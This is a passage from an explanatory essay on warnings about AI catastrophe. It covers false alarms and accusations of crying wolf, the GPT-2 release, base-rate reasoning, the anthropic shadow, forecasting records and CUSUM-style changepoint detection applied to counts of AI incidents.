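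The calculation assumes that the villagers keep coming. If a warning works only half the time, the acceptable number of false alarms falls from 99 to 49. False alarms also interrupt and worry the villagers, who may stop listening to avoid this. If each false alarm makes 2% of the remaining villagers stop responding, only 14% would respond to the real alarm after 99 false ones. Assuming that those who stop are no longer disturbed by alarms and do not help against the wolf, the acceptable number of false alarms is then 54. The 2% is invented, and the tornado studies disagree on whether the true figure is above zero, but even a slow loss of listeners makes a large difference over many alarms.

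A false alarm by one person leaves less attention for the next person's warning. This matters more for AI than for tornadoes because anyone can issue a warning about AI, and the public may hold one campaigner's exaggeration against a researcher who had nothing to do with it. The National Weather Service issues all official tornado warnings and can keep a record of its errors.

The rule also can't help anyone choose between warnings about extinction, because the loss is so large that almost any probability passes the test. The choice then depends on $e$, whether the warning will lead anybody to do something useful, and on how much the warning weakens later ones. A tenth statement that the danger exists may prevent very little, but a first report that the danger has started growing faster could prevent more if a decision depends on it.

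Grace proposes to address reckless warnings by recording people's predictions and scoring them. This would be fairer than denouncing each warning that doesn't come true, but it needs many predictions. If a careful forecaster gives 20 separate warnings, each of a disaster with a 5% chance, the probability that none of the disasters happens is 36%. If an alarmist gives 20 warnings of disasters that really have a 0.5% chance each, that probability is 90%. Twenty unfulfilled warnings are therefore only 2.5 times as likely to come from the alarmist as from the careful forecaster, if both were equally likely at the start, and a single unfulfilled warning is almost no evidence either way.

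### Why people hold warnings back

The rule takes into account a warning's good and bad effects on everyone. But the person who gives the warning takes much of the blame if it is wrong, while others get most of the benefit if it is right.

In *Crying Wolf* (2024), Lucius Caviola and colleagues report ten studies with 5,342 participants. People were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected that, if nothing happened, others would see them as alarmist and blame them for wasted resources. The pattern appeared for natural, technological and financial risks, in American and Chinese samples, and among AI researchers and local policymakers. People were more reluctant when they would be the only one giving the warning, and when there was no objective evidence for the risk. Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts give warnings anonymously.

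The first warning that AI risk has started rising faster would meet both conditions, because whoever notices the change first is alone and has little evidence. Measurements that others can check would help, since that person could then point to something besides personal judgement.

Coxon wrote in the resignation post that many executives and senior researchers at AI companies tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction of extinction but considers Coxon, who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, a credible witness on this point. One person's account can't show how common the practice is. If it is common, the number of public warnings depends partly on how safe people feel speaking, and it can jump when they feel safer.

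### The charge of crying wolf and selling fear

Critics accuse people who warn about AI of raising false alarms. At a conference in 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a "crying wolf problem", in which people discount the predictions because companies keep releasing AI systems and the world has not ended. Critics also accuse AI companies of using fear as advertising, since a product that could end civilization must be very powerful.

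People made both accusations again after Coxon's post. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, calls the warnings "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. Jones complains that journalists repeat round numbers such as 10% without asking for evidence, and that the public can no longer tell whether a new catastrophe is real or "an IPO lurks around the corner". But Jones also thinks AI could help build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and objects to the hype partly because it distracts from those risks.

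Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, criticizes the warnings more for their effect than their motive. He accepts that many people at the companies believe what they say, but he thinks a decade of talk about doom has made the leading companies richer and more powerful because investors respond to each alarm with more money. He offers no evidence that the alarms caused the investment, and rapid technical progress would both attract investors and frighten researchers.

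Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. Coxon had written that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and Hubinger had agreed. Serazio replies that the risk may be real, and that OpenAI and Anthropic may also stand to gain from the trillion-dollar stock market listings they were considering.

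The advertising theory fits some warnings, but it doesn't easily explain those from people who quit their jobs and accuse their former employers of recklessness, or the many that came before there were AI companies to promote. Neither sincerity nor a commercial motive settles how dangerous AI is, since sincere people are often wrong and an interested party may be telling the truth. The theory matters more for interpreting changes over time, because if companies benefit from fear, an upcoming stock market listing could make the warnings louder while the hazard rate stayed the same.

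A critic can show that a warning was a false alarm only if it made a prediction specific enough to have failed. The best-known warnings of 2023 made no such prediction. Neither the open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems nor the one-sentence statement on extinction gave a date for a catastrophe. That year Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, a forecast nobody can call wrong until 2043. Coxon says only that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and survival would not refute that. Warnings that no outcome can contradict also can't build up a record of success that would give people a reason to trust the next one.

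### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement, listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam. It did not mention extinction or a loss of human control. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and expected other researchers to be able to reproduce the model. The announcement's signatories included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic. Critics often cite GPT-2 as AI's original false alarm, but the announcement was more modest than the claim that OpenAI declared the model too dangerous to release.

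People disagreed about the decision from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a blog post published the next day, makes a case for releasing the model but does not claim to settle the matter. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers considered the decision a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, approved of a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Vanya Cohen, who had helped to recreate the model, argued that withholding it hindered defences more than imitators, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output.

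OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. It also had some evidence that the concern was reasonable. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but added that it could not know of every threat. It expected misuse to become more likely as such systems wrote more reliably.

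The warning had not come true for GPT-2 itself by then. This was a weak test, because OpenAI withheld the version it worried about most until November. When a precaution works, there is also no harm to observe. Programmers spent years before 2000 repairing computers that stored the year as two digits, and when little went wrong at New Year, many people concluded that there had never been a problem. The GPT-2 warning was at most a false alarm about spam and fake news, raised by a company that admitted its doubts, and the precaution delayed researchers by less than nine months. It provides very little evidence about how reliable warnings of extinction are.

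### Whether AI can have a fire alarm

An alarm gives information, which may be right or wrong. Alarms also have a social function, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.

Yudkowsky started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. 75% of the students who were alone reported it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. The researchers also tested eight groups of three real participants, and in five of them nobody reported the smoke. Each student looked to the others for signs of danger and saw people who were hiding their own worry.

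A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because the cause is usually a drill or a fault. In Yudkowsky's account, the alarm gets people out of the building because it creates *common knowledge*, meaning everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that no event would do the same for AGI until it was too late, because people can always find a reason to dismiss the latest advance.

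Experts may not see a breakthrough coming either. Wilbur Wright recalled saying in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he flew two years later. Yudkowsky described asking a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said AI would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The forecast held, since GPT-2's record score two years later was 70.7%. But the panel's hesitation supports Yudkowsky's point that experts who are confident AGI is far off struggle to say what AI won't be able to do in the near future.

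Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), questioning whether embarrassment explains the smoke experiment. A student might reasonably take two calm companions as evidence that the smoke was harmless. Real fire alarms are also less decisive than the argument requires. People often ignore them, and those who leave may be glad of an excuse or want to escape the noise. Societies have acted on many dangers for which there was never a single alarm, as evidence accumulated and more people spoke openly. Grace concluded that a group that is failing to act has other ways to start, and that waiting for a fire alarm, or despairing of one, distracts from them.

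Later events support Grace's view that people would speak up. The Center for AI Safety said its 2023 statement was partly meant to create common knowledge of how many experts took the risk seriously. After Coxon and Hubinger spoke out in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist said something similar. Yudkowsky could answer that talking about a danger is not the same as acting on it, and that companies kept training stronger models after both episodes.

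A fire alarm is also connected to a smoke detector, so it provides some information about the fire. Neither the 2023 statement nor the 2026 posts were based on a measurement of danger.

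## Why a long quiet record anchors estimates of danger

People weigh a warning against what they already believe about the danger. For AI, much of that belief comes from experience, which is reassuring because people have been predicting trouble since 1951 and no catastrophe has come. *Base-rate anchoring* means holding an estimate of danger too close to its past frequency after conditions have changed.

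### "People have warned for years and nothing happened"

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. For many years people have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. No such catastrophe has happened.
3. If the danger had been large in those years, a catastrophe would probably have happened by now.
4. The danger today is about the same as it was then.

The conclusion is that the danger today is small. Nobody disputes the first two premises, and the third is arithmetic. If the hazard rate had been 10% a year, the chance of thirty quiet years would be only 4%, while at 1% a year it would be 74%. Thirty quiet years are therefore strong evidence against a steady rate of 10% but hardly any evidence against a steady rate of 1%.

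The fourth premise, that the hazard rate has stayed constant or at least has not risen, is the weak one. Without it, the argument shows only that the danger used to be small, when AI systems could do much less, and supports no conclusion about today. Most people who give warnings would agree that the danger used to be small. Turing expected machines to take control eventually, and Hubinger calls the risk from present models low.

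If a bridge carries heavier lorries every year and an engineer objects to each increase, each safe crossing shows only that the bridge can hold that weight. The engineer still looks more foolish after every crossing, despite never having said which lorry would be too heavy.

### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. Suppose that an event has the same unknown chance $p$ every year, that the years are independent, and that at the start every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After $n$ years without the event, the chance that it happens next year is

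$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

Counting from Turing's warning in 1951 gives 75 quiet years and a chance of 1 in 77, or 1.3%. Counting from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives four quiet years and a chance of 1 in 6, or 17%. The estimates differ only because they count different years as trials of the same danger, and the formula doesn't determine which years to count.

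Laplace's rule is also less reassuring than people who cite a quiet record might expect. After $n$ quiet years, it gives an even chance of at least one event in the next $n+1$, so 75 quiet years would leave a 50% chance of catastrophe in the following 76. This estimate is high largely because the rule starts by treating every value of $p$ as equally plausible, which implies a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year. Hardly anyone would have thought catastrophe that likely with the computers of 1951. Someone who starts with a lower estimate will end with a lower one, but must still assume that $p$ never changes.

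### When the rate may have risen

Suppose now that the hazard rate used to be 1% a year, and that something, such as a jump in what AI systems can do, suggests it may have risen to 10%. A quiet year has a probability of 0.90 at the higher rate and 0.99 at the lower one. Each quiet year therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

$$\frac{0.90}{0.99} \approx 0.91.$$

An observer who starts at even odds that the rate has risen to 10% still gives that a 48% probability after one quiet year. Halving the odds takes about seven quiet years. If the rate is 10%, the chance of a catastrophe during those seven years is 52%, so an observer who waits for them to pass is slightly more likely to see the catastrophe than to be reassured. The quiet years before the possible change don't help, because they are evidence that the old rate was low, which the observer already accepted.

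The rate might also change at any time. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a permanent jump from 1% to 10%, and that the observer starts out certain that the jump has not happened. After ten quiet years, the probability that it has happened is 12%. After twenty it is 17%, and it eventually levels off at about 20%. Laplace's estimate falls throughout the same period. The probability of a jump rises because every year brings another opportunity for one, and a quiet year is only weak evidence against it. These rates are invented, but the same problem arises for any rare event whose rate may change. Detecting a jump sooner requires data that arrive more often than catastrophes do. A statistical test such as CUSUM, which keeps a running total of departures from the baseline, can then be applied to those data.

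### How people revise their estimates

The calculations above use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Psychologists have tested how closely people follow it by, for example, showing them poker chips drawn from one of two bags and asking which bag the chips came from. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, summarized many such experiments. People change their minds in an orderly way but too little, and need two to five observations to move as far as one should move them. Edwards called this *conservatism*. Someone who starts at even odds and sees evidence that justifies 97% confidence would reach only 67% to 85%.

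Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people revised their estimates less than the evidence warranted. This conservatism was weaker when each observation carried less information, and people's starting estimates did not affect it. If people are similarly conservative about AI, and a useful measurement of progress appears every three months, they might need two to five measurements, or six to fifteen months, to be as convinced as the first measurement should have made them.

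Other experiments found the opposite fault, with people drawing confident conclusions from tiny samples. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky reconciled the two findings in 1992. People pay too much attention to how striking the evidence is and too little to how reliable it is. If a coin lands on one side 70% of the time and people have to judge which side, 4 heads in 5 tosses seem more convincing than 32 heads in 60. But the longer run is better evidence that the coin favours heads, because only the surplus of heads over tails matters, and it is four in the longer run and three in the shorter.

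Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, extended this idea to situations that change. They showed 40 people at the University of Chicago a series of red and blue balls drawn by a computer. At first the balls came from a mostly red bin. Before any draw, the computer might switch permanently to a mostly blue one, and after each draw participants gave the probability that it had switched. The bins were easy to tell apart in some rounds (90% one colour against 10%) and hard in others (60% against 40%). The chance of a switch before each draw ranged from 2% to 20%. Participants could see these numbers on the screen throughout.

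If the first ball is blue, the probability of a switch is 3% when the bins are most similar and switches are rarest, but 69% when the bins are most distinct and switches are most frequent. Participants responded to this difference, but not enough. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*, because people react mainly to the signal they see and neglect the system that produced it. People underreact most when change is common and signals are clear, and are most prone to overreact when change is rare and signals are noisy.

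This pattern is relative, since participants in Massey and Wu's experiment underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions. In the clearest and least stable condition, a blue ball should typically have raised the estimate by 23 percentage points but raised it by only 12. In the noisiest and most stable condition, it should have raised the estimate by 6 points but raised it by 2. The experiment is therefore better evidence of slow reactions to change than of false alarms.

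In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave each of 240 students 20 rounds with the same pair of bins and the same switching rate, and told them after every round when the switch had happened. System neglect shrank only modestly with practice, mostly where the signals were clear. This time students did overreact in the noisiest, most stable conditions. A brain-imaging study with 30 participants, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, found that the same model described the participants' judgements well.

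If people treat AI the same way, they will underreact to careful measurements taken during rapid change and overreact to ambiguous incidents when little is changing. But Massey and Wu's participants knew how often switches happened and how informative each ball was, and nobody knows the equivalent numbers for AI.

The experiment also gave no evidence that quiet periods make people complacent. A red ball, the equivalent of a quiet year, should have lowered the typical estimate by about 3 points, but participants left it almost unchanged. They underreacted to reassuring evidence as well as to alarming evidence. However, ten draws in a laboratory are very different from several decades without a disaster, so a longer quiet record could still make people complacent.

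### The forecaster who always says no

A person can have an excellent record on rare dangers without looking at any evidence. In "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", Scott Alexander gives the example of a security guard in a building that almost never gets robbed. Whenever the guard hears a noise, it turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is still nearly always right, but he no longer protects the building, and Alexander suggests replacing him with a rock that has "there are no robbers" written on it.

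The same thing happens with the two alarm systems from the earlier example, where danger is present on 1% of days. The original system is right on 90% of days and the better one on 98.9%, but a rock labeled "no danger" is right on 99%, even though it misses every dangerous day. Its label is the same whether or not there is danger, so reading it should not change anyone's estimate.

Alexander worries more about institutions. An organisation that rewards people for being right will promote those who always say no and punish those who sometimes raise an alarm. After enough years, all its experts may be privately relying on the same rule. Their agreement then looks like several independent judgements when it is only one, and the organisation becomes more certain than the rule can justify.

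Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *Rock is Strong*, concedes that anyone who only wants an answer that is almost always right can often get it from the rock. This defence is fair, but it doesn't help people whose job is to spot the exceptions. Alexander returned to the scoring problem in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), pointing out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He recommends comparing forecasters with one another on the same questions. For catastrophes that takes a very long time, because a good forecaster and a rock will have almost the same score until a catastrophe happens.

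### The case for base rates

Rejecting predictions of disaster by default is still a sensible place to start. Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and far fewer did. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, sued because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but it has run for years without doing so. Someone who dismissed every such prediction unread would have saved a lot of time and made few mistakes.

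Ryan Briggs has applied this reasoning to AI. According to *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a blog post that disagrees with him, Briggs pointed out that many people have predicted that superior beings would end the world, and that as far as anyone knows they have always been wrong. In a comment under the post, Briggs says his main claim was that the story of AI risk closely resembles messianic prophecy in a modern, secular form.

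Briggs's argument assumes that people who warn about AI are no more reliable than those who predicted earlier apocalypses. It doesn't rely on a constant hazard rate. The assumption is hard to judge because it depends on which earlier predictions one uses for comparison. Expert warnings about a specific technology have a better record than prophecies. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and later measurements proved them right. But they were warning of serious harm rather than extinction.

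A base rate is also only a starting point. Suppose that one in a thousand predictions of technological doom is correct. Someone who knows nothing else about a new prediction should give it a 0.1% chance of being correct. If they then find evidence that is a hundred times more likely if the prediction is true than if it is false, the chance rises to about 9%. A sceptic who still says 0.1% is anchoring on the base rate, though it would also be a mistake to ignore the base rate and say 99%.

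### Survivorship and the anthropic shadow

No list of past predictions of human extinction could include one that came true, because nobody would be left to write the list. The post that disagrees with Briggs makes this its main reply and concludes that, for all we know, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

The idea comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, who were writing mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of past events that nobody could have survived to observe. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if it does. Among the worlds that still have people at the end, the share with an eruption in their past is

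$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 9\%.$$

The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high as the estimate based on history. The deadlier the event, the larger this gap. For an event that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have no confidence in such an estimate.

Critics reply that the 9% is correct but that the conclusion does not follow. Toby Crisford argued this in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, and Thomas (2024) gives the fullest version in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Thomas imagines a man, Jacob, who tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. Jacob's dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads, but this time it stays silent. Silence is more likely if there were few heads. Once Jacob has counted the heads, however, the silence gives him no more information about the coin, and he should trust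 his count. Similarly, once geologists have counted past eruptions, humanity's survival adds no further evidence about how often volcanoes erupt.

The calculation by Ćirković and colleagues leaves out the fact that people are more likely to exist in worlds where eruptions are rare. Our existence is therefore evidence of a low rate, and Thomas shows that this exactly offsets the bias they describe, even though we could never have observed our own extinction. Thomas applies the same reasoning to humanity's roughly 200,000 years of existence. Surviving that long is a million times more likely if the natural extinction rate is 1 in 100 million a year than if it is about 1 in 14,000.

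Thomas admits that part of the argument depends on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence. Thomas's argument still seems the better one, because the reasoning behind the anthropic shadow gives the wrong answer for the coin and nobody has clearly explained why extinction should be different. If Thomas is right, survivorship is a poor reply to Briggs, and a quiet record is evidence of a low rate. But Thomas's models also assume a constant rate, which is reasonable for asteroids over 200,000 years but much less so for AI, where the systems people worry about most do not exist yet.

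### How forecasters have done on AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress can now be compared with what happened, and the comparison can show whether even careful forecasters rely too heavily on the past.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents forecast the *time horizon* of AI models, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey began, the best model could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours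 among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters, and 3 among the public.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the other two forecasts. The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, close to the long-run trend METR reported in 2025, so they may simply have extended that trend. A single model can also land well above an unchanged trend, so this result alone doesn't show that progress had sped up.

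Forecasters missed by more in the institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, were further off than the experts, possibly because they relied more on base rates.

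The panel has since raised its expectations, but not by much. In mid-2025 and again in the 2026 survey, the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly moved. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Such small changes could reflect conservatism or a reasonable response to nine months of news, given that the question concerns 2040. Unlike the experiments with coloured balls, the survey has no correct answer to compare them with.

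One sign of anchoring is a long run of revisions in the same direction. Forecasters who use all their evidence should not be able to predict which way they will revise an estimate next, because if they expected to raise it later, they could raise it now. The impact question has only one revision so far, which is too few to show whether its forecasters are anchored.

The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts more often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* reports that two of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median estimate of when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, a change made over three months. The group's next report, *Q2.5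 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved its dates only slightly earlier. Forecasters who had stayed too close to the old pace throughout would have kept moving their dates earlier, but these two moved theirs later in 2025.

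## Statistical tests for a change in rate

Catastrophes are rare, but lesser events happen often enough to count every month, and the counts can reveal a change in rate that nobody would notice otherwise. Counts also vary by chance, however. If AI systems cause an average of two incidents a month, some months will have none and others will have five. A month with five could be due to a higher rate or to chance alone.

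Statisticians call this the changepoint problem. A series follows one pattern until an unknown moment and a different pattern afterwards, and someone watching the data arrive must decide when to announce the change. Announcing it on weak evidence causes false alarms, while waiting for strong evidence lengthens the *detection delay*, the time between the change and the alarm. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in their survey *Beyond boundaries*, describe this trade-off as the essence of the problem. A better method can shorten the delay for a given rate of false alarms, but no method eliminates the trade-off.

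Statisticians measure a method's performance by the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, written $\gamma$, and the average detection delay when something has. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to fix the lowest acceptable $\gamma$ and then look for the method with the shortest delay.

### The CUSUM procedure

Manufacturers were the first to need a solution to this problem, because a machine that drifts out of adjustment keeps making defective products until somebody notices. The control charts that Walter Shewhart developed in the 1920s and 1930s compare each new measurement with fixed limits. They catch large faults quickly but make no use of earlier measurements, so a small, lasting fault can go unnoticed for a long time. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total of the evidence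 instead, a procedure known as CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum".

Suppose that incidents happen independently of one another, at an average of $\lambda_0$ a month before the change and $\lambda_1$ a month after it. A month with $x$ incidents then provides this much evidence that the rate has changed:

$$Z = x \ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0).$$

$Z$ is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of seeing $x$ incidents at the new rate divided by the probability at the old one. It is positive when the count fits the new rate better and negative when it fits the old rate better. Its unit is the *nat*, and one nat multiplies the odds of a change by about 2.7. Each month, CUSUM adds the new evidence to the total $W$ and replaces any negative total with zero:

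$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + Z_n), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The alarm sounds when $W$ reaches a threshold chosen in advance.

The reset to zero matters most after a long quiet period. Without it, years of low counts would push the total far below zero, and a real increase in the rate would have to make up that deficit before it could raise an alarm.

If the rate doubles from 2 incidents a month to 4, the evidence from a month with $x$ incidents is $0.69x - 2$. A month with two incidents subtracts 0.61, a month with three adds almost nothing, and a month with five adds 1.47. A threshold of $\ln 120 = 4.79$ guarantees that the average time to a false alarm is at least 120 months. In this invented series, the rate doubles at the start of month 7.

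| Month | Incidents | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.61 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | +0.77 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.61 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 5 | +1.47 | 1.55 |
| 8 | 3 | +0.08 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 4 | +0.77 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 2 | −0.61 | 1.78 |
| 11 | 6 | +2.16 | 3.94 |
| 12 | 5 | +1.47 | 5.41 (alarm) |

The alarm came after six months of data at the new rate. The four incidents in month 3 raised the total, but the next two months brought it back to zero. Month 10 looked normal even though the rate had already doubled.

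Judging each month separately works less well than CUSUM. An alarm that triggers in any month with seven or more incidents would give a false alarm about every 221 months, and it would never have triggered in this series. It takes nine months on average to detect the doubling, while CUSUM, with its threshold set for equally rare false alarms, takes between five and six.

CUSUM needs both rates in advance, and it works less well if they are wrong. If the rate rises only to 3 a month, the evidence averages 0.08 a month and the total climbs very slowly. The statistician Gary Lorden handled an unknown new rate by having the procedure search at every step for the starting date and new rate that best fit the data. If the old rate was actually 2.5 a month, false alarms become more common because ordinary counts are already above the assumed rate. The procedure also responds to any change in the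 count, including one caused by a new definition of an incident.

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) replaces the alarm with a probability. The method tracks the *run length*, the time since the last change. With each new observation, every possible run either grows by one or drops to zero. The method weighs these possibilities by how well each run predicted the observation and by how often changes happen. The user has to supply that frequency and a range of plausible rates, but not the specific rates before and after a change. Adams and MacKay tested it on coal-mine explosions that killed ten or more people between 1851 and 1962, a series whose rate fell around the time of an 1887 safety law. For the invented series above, a simplified version with both rates known and a 1-in-120 chance of a change each month puts the probability that the rate has doubled at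 1% after month 6, 13% after month 10, 58% after month 11 and 86% after month 12. This is more informative than an on-off alarm, but somebody still has to decide what probability is high enough to act on, which brings back the same trade-off.

### How long detection takes

In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), Lorden analysed how quickly any method could detect a change while keeping false alarms rare. The answer depends on the information $I$, the average evidence that each period supplies once the change has happened. For counts,

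$$I = \lambda_1 \ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0), \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}.$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to finding the point where a language model starts making things up, explains the detection delay simply. To keep false alarms as rare as one in $\gamma$ periods, a test must collect $\ln\gamma$ nats of evidence before stopping. Each period provides $I$ nats on average, so the delay is $\ln\gamma / I$ periods.

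This delay is a worst case, which assumes that the observations before the change were as unhelpful as possible, for instance because they had just brought the CUSUM total down to zero. Lorden proved that for large $\gamma$ no method can have a shorter worst-case delay than the formula gives, and that CUSUM achieves that delay. George Moustakides showed in 1986 that CUSUM, with the right threshold, has the shortest worst-case delay for any $\gamma$.

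When the rate doubles from 2 to 4 a month, $I = 4 \times 0.693 - 2 = 0.77$ nats a month. With one false alarm per 120 months, the delay is $4.79 / 0.77$, or about 6 months. An exact calculation for CUSUM gives about 5 months. The table shows the delays from the formula for other changes from the same starting rate.

| New monthly rate (old rate: 2) | Information per month | Delay, one false alarm per 120 months | Delay, one per 1,200 months |
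|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 nats | 22 months | 33 months |
| 4 | 0.77 nats | 6.2 months | 9.2 months |
| 6 | 2.59 nats | 1.8 months | 2.7 months |

Making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the delay by only about half, because the delay depends on the logarithm of $\gamma$. The size of the change matters far more, since a 50% rise takes more than three times as long to detect as a doubling. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) points out that the delay is inversely proportional to the information, so faint changes take a long time to detect.

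The same formula applies to catastrophes. Suppose they are survivable, so they can happen more than once, and their rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 a year. Each year then provides only 0.039 nats of information. With one false alarm a century, the formula gives a delay of $4.61 / 0.039$, or about 119 years.

That figure can't be right for the best method, because a rule that sounded an alarm at random once a century, without using the data, would have an average delay of 100 years. The formula is an approximation for very rare false alarms, and one a century is not rare when catastrophes come once a decade. An exact calculation for CUSUM gives an average delay of about 25 years, during which roughly five catastrophes would happen at the new rate.

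Even the 25-year detection time depends on a lax standard, which allows one false alarm for every ten catastrophes at the old rate. The monthly example allowed only one for every 240 incidents. Under that stricter standard, detecting the doubling in catastrophes would take most of a century.

Counting catastrophes therefore cannot detect a change in their rate in time to be useful. If the catastrophe is extinction, we could not count a second one. A better statistical test wouldn't help, because CUSUM already extracts the evidence as fast as possible. After the rate doubles, each event provides an average of about 0.19 nats of evidence, whether events happen weekly or once a decade, so faster detection requires more frequent events. In the hallucination study, each token (a word or part of one) provided about 3.5 nats, so a few tokens could be enough. For AI risk, frequent data have to come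 from a proxy, and an alarm then shows only that the proxy has changed.

### Trend breaks in a rising series

Some proxies rise even when nothing unusual is happening. AI models' scores on capability tests go up every year, so detecting a change in pace means checking whether the scores have started to rise faster, not whether they have set a new record.

CUSUM can handle such a series if it runs on the monthly gains instead of the scores. Suppose the monthly gain has a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1 point. If the pace doubles, each month provides 0.5 nats of evidence, and with one false alarm per 120 months the formula gives a delay of about ten months. If the standard deviation doubles to 2 points, the delay is four times as long, about 38 months. AI models also come out at irregular intervals, so there may not be a gain to measure every month.

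Analysts therefore often fit a line with a bend in it to the scores themselves:

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta t + \delta \max(0,\; t - \tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is the date of the bend, or *breakpoint*. The slope is $\beta$ before it and $\beta + \delta$ after it, and the slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. The usual way to find $\tau$ is to try every possible date and keep the one whose line best fits the data.

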